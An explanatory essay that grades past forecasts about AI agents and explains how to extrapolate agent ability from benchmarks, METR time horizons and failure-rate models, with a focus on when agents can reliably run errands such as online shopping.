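| Q1 2024 | A new model reads screenshots and produces clicks and keystrokes | 50% | 28% | 6% |
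| Q3 2024 | Its developer trains it as a general assistant, and it causes a stir like ChatGPT's | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Q1 2025 | A bigger model with a better scaffold plays some games at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Q3 2025 | Many millions use it as a coworker, give it passwords and let it help with shopping | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Q1 2026 | The next version does nearly all its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
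| Q3 2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo later said this scenario was a thought experiment and had never been his median, though his median for AGI, 2027, was only about a year later than in the scenario. He was replying to a commenter who had reviewed the dialogue about a year after it took place. The commenter found the scenario somewhat too aggressive for 2024, but noted that it was unclear what Kokotajlo had meant by it. A few years later, Kokotajlo thought the world had roughly reached the Q3 2025 stage, a few months late. The final stage had not happened by the third quarter of 2026. One of the participants had warned at the time that the stages were too vague to judge, and it is indeed hard to say when an agent became popular enough to count as another ChatGPT.

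Erdil's more specific expectations were too slow. In his median scenario, individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year after ten years, and AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five. AI won gold in 2025, less than two years after his forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue times twelve) was about $50 billion in November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). By then Erdil had shortened his estimate from 40 years to 30, citing revenue in particular. Agents' coherence over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected, so he did not shorten it further.

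### Cotra's verdict

Around the end of 2024, Cotra described in a comment under Habryka's dialogue what she had expected of agents. At about the time of the dialogue, she had begun funding agent benchmarks with tasks that took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected agents to come close to the maximum score in two to three years. She had guessed that by the end of 2024 they would reliably do moderately difficult half-hour tasks but struggle with anything over an hour.

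Agents could already do self-contained programming tasks that took experts several hours, and they seemed likely to reach top scores on the benchmarks in 12 to 18 months. Cotra concluded that their ability to do tasks of a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected. Friends who used agents regularly told her they got real value from assigning them tasks of up to an hour.

One commenter disputed the claim about several hours, citing results from CyBench, a set of computer security challenges that Cotra had cited. Government testers found that the models they tried failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Another commenter replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary specialist would need much longer. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that whether a task counts as taking several hours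 depends heavily on who is doing it.

She had expected the consumer assistant at about the same time as AI that could do half-hour coding tasks, but it did not appear. She wrote that she had once again overestimated how useful AI would be to anyone but programmers.

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about what the missing assistant implied. Cotra argued that people normally expect a technology to be slightly useful, then more useful, long before it becomes extremely powerful, so the missing assistant was at least some evidence that powerful AI was further away. Her forecasts would have matched Kokotajlo's if the assistant had arrived as well as the faster benchmark progress. Kokotajlo thought its absence was little evidence of this, because he expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. He reasoned that a company that had run a popular assistant for two years should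 be able to build a version that greatly accelerated its own research. This can now be tested, because if the personal agents of 2026 count as popular and useful, then by his reasoning superintelligence should arrive in 2027 or 2028.

### The "year of agents"

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. According to Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

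Altman reasoned mostly from price and scale. In February he asked readers to imagine a software agent that could eventually do tasks that take up to a couple of days, and then to imagine a million of them. But he expected such an agent to need a lot of human supervision and to be "surprisingly bad" at some things. In June he wrote that 2025 had already brought agents that could do real cognitive work, and gave computer programming as his example.

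The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) counted Altman's forecast as a failure, but it paraphrased him as expecting "fully autonomous" AI in the workforce, which is stronger than what he wrote. If joining the workforce means replacing paid workers, the forecast did fail in 2025. If it means supervised use that changes how a company works, there is a good case that the forecast came true in programming, but a poor one elsewhere. Weil's forecast about booking hotel rooms is easier to judge. Agents could attempt such bookings in 2025, but most people did not come to rely on them.

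Gary Marcus, the critic who disputed Alexander's bet, predicted in January 2025 that companies would hype agents all year and that agents would remain far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. His prediction fits that year's consumer agents well. But the exception made it hard to prove wrong, since Marcus could count programming as a narrow use.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. It draws on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, according to the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In its section for mid-2025, "Stumbling Agents", companies advertise personal assistants that can order a burrito and that ask the user to confirm purchases, but few people use them much. More specialised agents meanwhile start to change programming and research. This was the most accurate of the 2025 forecasts about agents, but it looked only a few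 months ahead, and OpenAI had already released Operator.

Forecasts for later years have been less steady. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the revised forecast put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved forecasts earlier, including Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", which went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. That definition of replacing paid workers is exact, but it covers only one occupation at a few companies.

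In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. He meant agents that a company could employ like interns. Existing agents could not keep learning on the job or use a computer well enough, and he expected fixing such problems to take about ten years. Like Rickard's forecast, his forecast allows for useful supervised agents much earlier, so products such as Dots do not refute it.

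### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra scored her numerical forecasts for 2025 and found the opposite of her earlier pattern. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. She had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. She suspected that the starting figure was too low. If it was $6.4 billion, as a friend suggested, revenue grew almost fivefold instead of sevenfold, which is still faster than she had predicted. However, revenue also comes from chatbots, and it does not measure how many people trust an agent to shop.

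Her forecast for the end of 2026 was $110 billion in revenue for the same three companies. This looks slightly too low. The total includes OpenAI's $50 billion, and Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

She also forecast a time horizon of 24 hours, meaning that the best agent would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she considered her software forecasts "much too conservative". In November METR, the evaluation group where she now works, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This is close to her original forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks, so the forecast may have been less accurate than it looks.

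Cotra's forecasts about logistics are closer to what a shopping agent does. She was about 80% confident that by 31 December 2026 AI could organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests, including the date, invitations, replies, food and decorations, within a budget. She was about equally confident that it could not yet organise a typical wedding for 100, which involves negotiating with caterers, photographers and other vendors. Both are demonstration-level questions, because she asked only whether AI could do the task for roughly what a person would charge. Where a test would be impractical, she plans to rely on the judgment of well-informed friends.

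One of her forecasts about what AI would not do has already failed. She did not expect AI to write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. Business has been harder for AI than mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites both a mathematical breakthrough and AI's continued struggle to run a business among its main pieces of evidence.

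### The record, and what the errors have in common

| Forecast | Made | Level | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AI assistants work in 2026 | August 2021 | Everyday product | Broadly right, though by a different route |
| Kokotajlo: buying a USB stick works fine by 2024 | December 2022 | Supervised use or higher | Too early by at least a year |
| LessWrong sceptic: applications stay in a "twilight of almost working" | December 2022 | Everyday product | Wrong for programming, right for shopping until at least 2025 |
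| Rickard: full autonomy at least ten years away | 2023 | Unsupervised use and paid replacement | Open until 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil: AI can do 99% of remote jobs in 4, 13 and 40 years | November 2023 | Paid replacement | Open, and Erdil has shortened his estimate |
| Cotra: an assistant for flights and shopping arrives alongside half-hour coding | About 2023 | Everyday product | Wrong, coding came first |
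| Altman: agents may join the workforce in 2025 | January 2025 | Supervised use or paid replacement | Defensible for supervised programming, otherwise wrong |
| Marcus: agents stay unreliable in 2025 outside narrow uses | January 2025 | Unsupervised use | Mostly right, with a generous exception |
| *AI 2027*: stumbling personal assistants in mid-2025 | April 2025 | Below everyday product | Right |
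| Karpathy: a decade of agents | October 2025 | Paid replacement | Open until about 2035 |
| Cotra: $110 billion in revenue and a 24-hour time horizon | January 2026 | None directly | Both probably a little low |
| Cotra: a child's party but not a wedding | January 2026 | Demonstration | Due on 31 December 2026 |

Many of these errors come from treating agents as a single technology that becomes useful for every task at the same time. A developer can test a program automatically thousands of times and train a model on the results. Training a model to buy a USB stick is harder, even though most adults can buy one, because a purchase involves someone else's shop, the buyer's unstated preferences and real money. Programmers can also check an agent's work and undo it, so they began using agents under supervision at a success rate that would be poor for shopping.

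The optimists also tended to predict the parts of an agent correctly but expected the finished product too early. Kokotajlo foresaw scaffolds and models that write notes to themselves, but he expected the shopping errand to work by 2024. Adept showed a model operating a web browser in September 2022, and personal agents for the general public followed about four years later. This is only one case, but a forecaster who has just seen an impressive demonstration should probably allow years rather than months before ordinary customers use the product.

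Sceptics more often mistook current obstacles for lasting ones. Rickard's cost figure of $3 million a year was accurate for the agent he described, but it depended on a price that soon fell. Erdil expected revenue to take a decade to reach a level that OpenAI passed in three years.

Always moving optimists' forecasts later and sceptics' forecasts earlier would be too simple a correction for this. Cotra underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated usefulness up to 2024, then overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated usefulness for 2025, perhaps because she had learned from her earlier mistakes. A writer at The Argument, who also reviewed forecasts for 2025, found that those based on people's feelings about AI did badly.

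The record is also a biased sample. Kokotajlo wrote his essay for a workshop that encouraged others to write such stories, and his is famous largely because so much of it came true. Its success is good evidence that he understood the technology in 2021, but weaker evidence that detailed stories forecast reliably, because hardly anyone goes back to grade the stories that failed.

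## Extrapolating from benchmarks and time horizons

A forecaster can extend a measured trend instead of writing a detailed story. This requires knowing what agents can do now, how fast they are improving, and how much ability the task demands. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, can supply the first two. The forecaster has to estimate the third, which is often the least reliable.

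### What makes a benchmark informative

In 2023, almost no benchmark could resolve disagreements about agents. At a forecasting tournament in late 2022, experts who worried about AI and experts who did not gave the same forecasts for tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so the scores could not show which group was right. Open Philanthropy therefore offered funding for agent benchmarks that would change people's minds, and had awarded $25 million by July 2024. Its main criteria were construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

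Construct validity is a term from psychology for how closely a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. For example, a survey of life satisfaction may get high scores from unhappy people who want to look content. Open Philanthropy wanted to measure how much agents would soon affect the real world, so it preferred tasks that come up in real professions. It was wary of games because nobody knows how much real-world impact a given level of skill at chess implies.

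A task is consequential if an agent that could do it would clearly matter to the economy or pose serious risks. Open Philanthropy's extreme example was a test proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI system has to make a million dollars. As a more modest standard, Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks to take an expert in a common, well-paid profession at least a few hours.

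Several benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50% in a short time, which gives forecasters little warning. Scores on a continuous scale rise gradually as agents improve, so Open Philanthropy suggested mixing easy and hard tasks and giving partial credit. One of its sample tasks was to prepare a nice meal for four people, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget and with two hours to prepare. The agent would have to order the ingredients through a site like Instacart and hire someone to help cook. If the evaluator only recorded whether dinner was served, an agent that ordered the right food but hired nobody would score the same as one that never found the grocery site.

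Most agent benchmarks in 2023 tested simple tasks on the web, such as looking up a piece of information. One was WebShop, the simulated shop used in the ReAct experiments. Open Philanthropy accepted that these tasks were realistic but found them far too small. Even if an agent did all of them perfectly, no one could tell from that how close it was to doing a professional's job.

This objection is weaker for someone who only wants to know when agents will run errands, since buying a nightstand is an errand. For that person, the problem with WebShop is construct validity, because its simulated shop never declines a card, runs out of stock during checkout or requires proof that the customer is human.

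### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which puts short and long tasks on one continuous scale. Cotra's 24-hour forecast uses this measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group gets from a set of tasks to a single number:

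1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task in six separate runs.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the agent's success rate against the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

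If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the curve is

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))*

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks *β* averages about 0.6, so each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would be expected to complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

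A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the project. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

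The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth was probably faster by 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours of work, or a little over three working days, on a new set of harder tasks. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers a program can check, and none of these figures measures shopping.

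### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months it is *H × 2^(m/D)*. Setting this equal to the horizon that a task requires and solving for *m* gives the forecast:

*months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)*

METR's own figures imply a doubling time of 4.2 months rather than 3.6. They rise from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is log₂ 27 = 4.75 doublings in about 20 months.

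The two numbers differ mainly because they come from different calculations. The 4.2 months uses only the first and last points, while METR fits a line through many models, which need not pass through either of those points. The 4.2 also relies on announcement dates, and a model may come out well before METR publishes its horizon. At 3.6 months each, 4.75 doublings take 17 months, so a lag of three months would explain the whole difference. The tasks also changed, and if the new set had existed in March 2025 and the best model had scored 34 minutes on it instead of an hour, the two end points would also give 3.6 months.

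The choice matters little for near targets and a great deal for distant ones, as the formula shows when it starts from 27 hours:

| Target, in working time | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | At 4.2 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | 0.57 | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| A month (167 hours) | 2.63 | 9 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 6.21 | 22 months | 26 months | 43 months |

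A forecaster also has to choose how far back to start the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The horizon doubled every 131 days if the trend started in 2023 and every 89 days if it started in 2024. Models would reach the year-long task in about 27 months at the first rate and about 18 months at the second. A shorter window reflects a change of pace sooner, but the estimate is noisier because it uses fewer models.

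An error in the present horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time, because it shifts every date by the same amount. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Counting the people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time too.

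### Errands on a screen

Applying the formula to errands requires a time horizon for them, which METR's main series doesn't include. The nearest substitute is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated horizons from the published scores of nine other benchmarks. Software, mathematics contests and science questions all had horizons of roughly one to three hours and doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, based on OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop from screenshots, and WebArena, where they operate websites. The horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

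If the time horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter than the one for software, reaching today's software horizon takes log₂ 50 = 5.64 doublings. That is about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 40 months if it doubles every seven. METR put the lag at about two years.

The same ratio of 50 can be used to estimate when agents that work on a screen could order a USB stick. Ordering one by hand took five minutes in the earlier example, so an agent needs a five-minute horizon on screen tasks to complete half of such errands. Software agents would have a horizon of 250 minutes by then. On METR's larger task set, GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The estimated date is therefore autumn 2025. A ratio of 40 gives about August 2025, and a ratio of 100 gives early 2026.

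This reasonably matches the consumer agents of 2025, which could attempt a purchase but which most people did not rely on. A 50% success rate is also well above the 30% that made supervised use worthwhile in the earlier calculation. Agents became an everyday product with Dots and Muse, about a year after the 50% horizon crossing.

The estimate of 40 to 100 is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does for software. The task lengths came from the recorded demonstrations, with a correction for the 28% of tasks that people failed. OSWorld was also the only benchmark of its sort in the study. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that orders through an API doesn't use a mouse, so the ratio may be too pessimistic for API errands. But inaccurate clicks can't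 be the whole explanation, because agents did just as badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of the page as text.

Later scores suggest that computer use kept pace with software. On OSWorld, by Anthropic's figures, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.2% in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% six months later. People had scored 72.4% in the original study. METR's curve can turn such a rise into doublings, since the log-odds of success, divided by *β*, count how many doublings the horizon is above or below a typical task:

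*[ln(0.663 ÷ 0.337) − ln(0.422 ÷ 0.578)] ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.65 doublings*

That is about one doubling every 3.6 months. The exact agreement with METR's latest figure is a coincidence, because the calculation treats every task as equally long and borrows the slope from software. Still, the error would have to be large for the true trend to be flat. METR was unsure whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stall. This one did not stall in 2025, but at equal growth rates it did not catch up either, and the lag stayed at about 20 months.

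### Scores on tool calls

The most relevant benchmarks for agents that work through APIs require the model to choose and combine tool calls. MCP Atlas gives the model tools from real MCP servers and a question that requires several of them. Toolathlon sets longer tasks, which take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average and span applications such as email, calendars and online shops.

Claude Opus 4.5 completed 62.3% of MCP Atlas in November 2025, according to Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 38.6% of Toolathlon, the best result when that benchmark launched in October 2025. These results are now a year old. Time horizons double more than three times a year at the pace METR measured, so the results are more useful as a starting point for a trend than as a guide to present ability.

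The gap between the two is still informative. Both benchmarks test tool calls, yet someone could have cited one to show that agents mostly succeed and the other to show that they mostly fail. A forecaster using such a score should pick out the tasks that resemble the errand in question. Buying a USB stick, which took four or five tool calls in the earlier example, is closer to the tasks in MCP Atlas, while keeping an office in supplies, which involves emails, invoices and records, is closer to those in Toolathlon.

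### Forecasting a score instead of a horizon

Many benchmarks don't record how long their tasks take people, so a forecaster can only extrapolate the score. A straight line doesn't work because it soon passes 100%. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six alternatives, and in February 2025 published forecasts for three agent benchmarks. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software.

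Their chosen method has two steps. It first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. Elo is a system from chess, and here the rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The second step predicts the benchmark score from the rating. If *x* is the release date, *z* the rating and *y* the score, then

*z = cx + d*

*y = σ(ez + f)*

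where *σ* is an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1, and the data determine *c*, *d*, *e* and *f*. The detour has a practical advantage. Few leading models have scores on a new agent benchmark, but nearly all have a rating, so the first line can draw on many more models.

The researchers tested the methods on 38 older models and six older benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. For the best models of each period, the two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release date. A version that replaced Elo with a summary of each model's other benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2, but few new models had all the scores it required. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the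 results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified because the scaffold affects scores so much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the paper's own simple scaffold, which had a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and 62.2% in the best public one. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best.

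The best scores fell between the two forecasts. Progress had looked slow in August 2025, when a commenter under *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the top score was about 75% and that *AI 2027* had required 85% by the end of that month. Anthropic then reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, within the error expected from the backtest.

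The forecast of 54% was much too low. Sonnet 4.5 reached its 77.2% in a scaffold with only a shell and a file editor, even simpler than the one in the study. Nearly all of Pimpale and colleagues' data came from before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. They had warned that such models might beat the forecast. The newer models did, without being told, much of what an elaborate scaffold used to add, such as testing a fix and trying again. A trend fitted to one way of building agents can fail when developers find another, as this one did.

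### Where extrapolation goes wrong

A benchmark stops being useful when the best agents pass nearly everything. METR can locate the 50% point on its curve only if an agent fails a good number of tasks, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Its set of 228 tasks included 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a warning that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable.

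Small technical choices also matter more near the ceiling. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and barely changed for older ones. This made the trend slightly flatter without any change in the agents.

Adding new tasks solves this problem but can change the measured horizons of models already tested. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks, revised 53 and added 73. The measured horizons of the two GPT-4 versions it re-tested fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The November 2026 figures use another new task set, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,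 2026) reports that most of the human times in it are estimates. A forecasting question about time horizons should therefore name the version of the task set, because a revision could determine the answer.

The most serious bias comes from how people choose the tasks. A benchmark has to be easy to run and score, so its designers prefer tasks that a program can check. Such tasks are also the easiest to train models on, which is partly why agents became useful for programming before shopping. Agents therefore improve fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. In its comparison of domains, METR says that benchmarks are probably easier than real work in the same field, but that it does not know by how much.

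METR added some tasks that require judgment to its November 2026 report, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But there are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

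Shopping tasks are only partly checkable. A program can check that an order went through for the right product and within budget, but not whether the buyer would have preferred a slightly more expensive product that arrives sooner. Extrapolations from checkable tasks should therefore be more accurate for "buy this model" than for "buy me a good laptop", a distinction the LessWrong sceptic drew in 2022.

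Some forecasters think the bias is large enough to make the trend useless. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of agents. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from a general index of model ability, and some of the tasks staff gave to agents may have been impossible for anyone. Still, these errors would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33.

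The effect of such a gap on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. If real work is always 33 times harder than the benchmark, the formula still holds and every date becomes later by log₂ 33 ≈ 5 doublings, or about 18 months. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues it was between June and October 2026, then real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmark, and the delay grows with each doubling the forecast requires. Five months of data from one company are too little to tell whether the gap is stable or widening. Until more companies publish such figures, a forecaster can reasonably trust the formula for a target one or two doublings away, and should give a range of years for anything much further.

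## Working out whether an agent is reliable enough to leave alone

METR reports time horizons at a 50% success rate because that level is the easiest to estimate robustly, as Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). But a 50% success rate is a poor guide to usefulness, because very different agents can share it. Suppose one agent always orders an office's paper correctly and always gets the ink cartridges wrong, while another has an even chance of getting either order right. The office can leave the paper orders to the first agent, but it has to check every order the second one places.

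### How errors compound

An errand takes several steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and no mistake is corrected, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
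| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Ordering the USB stick took four or five tool calls. At five calls per order, an agent has to get each call right 99.9% of the time to meet the threshold in the sample question about unsupervised use, which was 99.5% of orders correct.

The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that misreads a request at the start may get several later steps wrong for the same reason. When errors cluster like this, more runs have no errors, so the overall success rate is higher than *pⁿ*.

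Long tasks can also make each step harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models an artificial task in which a program could check every step, then doubled the number of steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the early steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. An estimate of *p* from short errands may therefore be too high for long ones.

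### The constant-failure-rate model

Ord applied the same reasoning to time horizons, with human working time in place of steps. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, like a radioactive sample with a half-life:

*success = 2^(−task length ÷ horizon)*

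An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for the task length gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

*horizon at p = 50% horizon × log₂(1/p)*

The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported shrinks to 8.7 hours at 80% success and 23 minutes at 99%. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by about ten. If horizons double every 3.6 months, recovering that tenfold loss takes about a year. Ord estimated two years, using the older doubling time of seven months.

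METR has also measured 80% horizons, which are shorter than the model predicts. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as tdo quoted them in 2025.

| Model | Measured at 50% | Predicted at 80% | Measured at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

Ord considered the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error, but GPT-5's measured figure is little more than half the prediction. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the constant rate was probably wrong. Another researcher had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

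*success = 2^(−(task length ÷ horizon)^k)*

A *k* of 1 gives the constant failure rate, and a lower *k* means failures become rarer as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* below 1, typically around 0.6. Such an agent does better on very long tasks than the constant rate implies but worse on short ones, and short tasks matter more to someone who wants errands done reliably. The next table applies three curves to the 27-hour horizon. METR's own curve uses the average slope from the previous section.

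| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but the choice between them changes the 99% horizon by a factor of about 17. The large error in human completion times that ErnestScribbler considered would change it by a factor of 2.3. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

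METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To estimate one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to faulty tasks. If one task in a hundred were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. Task length is also a poor measure of difficulty among short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes.

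Subject to those warnings, the curves give a rough estimate of an agent's reliability at shopping. The previous section assumed that the horizon for working on a screen is 50 times shorter than for software, which would make it about 32 minutes now. On an order that takes a person five minutes, an agent would then succeed 90% of the time at a constant failure rate, 83% on METR's curve and 80% on the Weibull, all far below 99.5%.

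### Whether agents repair their mistakes

In 2023, Kokotajlo responded to the argument that errors compound by saying that an agent does not have to avoid errors if it can notice and repair them. An agent that gets 90% of steps right at the first attempt, and repairs none of its mistakes, completes about 35% of ten-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it completes about 90% of those tasks.

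It is hard to tell from time horizons whether agents correct their own mistakes. A constant failure rate fit their results well, which Ord took in 2025 as indirect evidence that they were bad at recovering. People's success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of tasks at 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at correcting themselves, though Ord noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

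Zhao makes this objection to the falling failure rates too. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 100 hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour. Across all tasks, 25% of attempts fail in the first hour, 17% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, and 11% of those still left fail in the third. The failure rate within each task stays constant. The overall rate falls, making the agent look steadier, because attempts at the hard tasks tend to fail first.

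Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao describes a concurrent analysis that used METR's repeated runs this way and found that failure rates rose during a task. But that result depends on the assumption that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task, and Zhao's own experiments include a case where it is harder.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested recovery more directly by making tools fail 20% of the time, with faults such as API and sign-in errors. Most of the 15 models did almost as well as they did without the faults. This is good evidence that agents can cope with errors that the software reports, such as a declined card.

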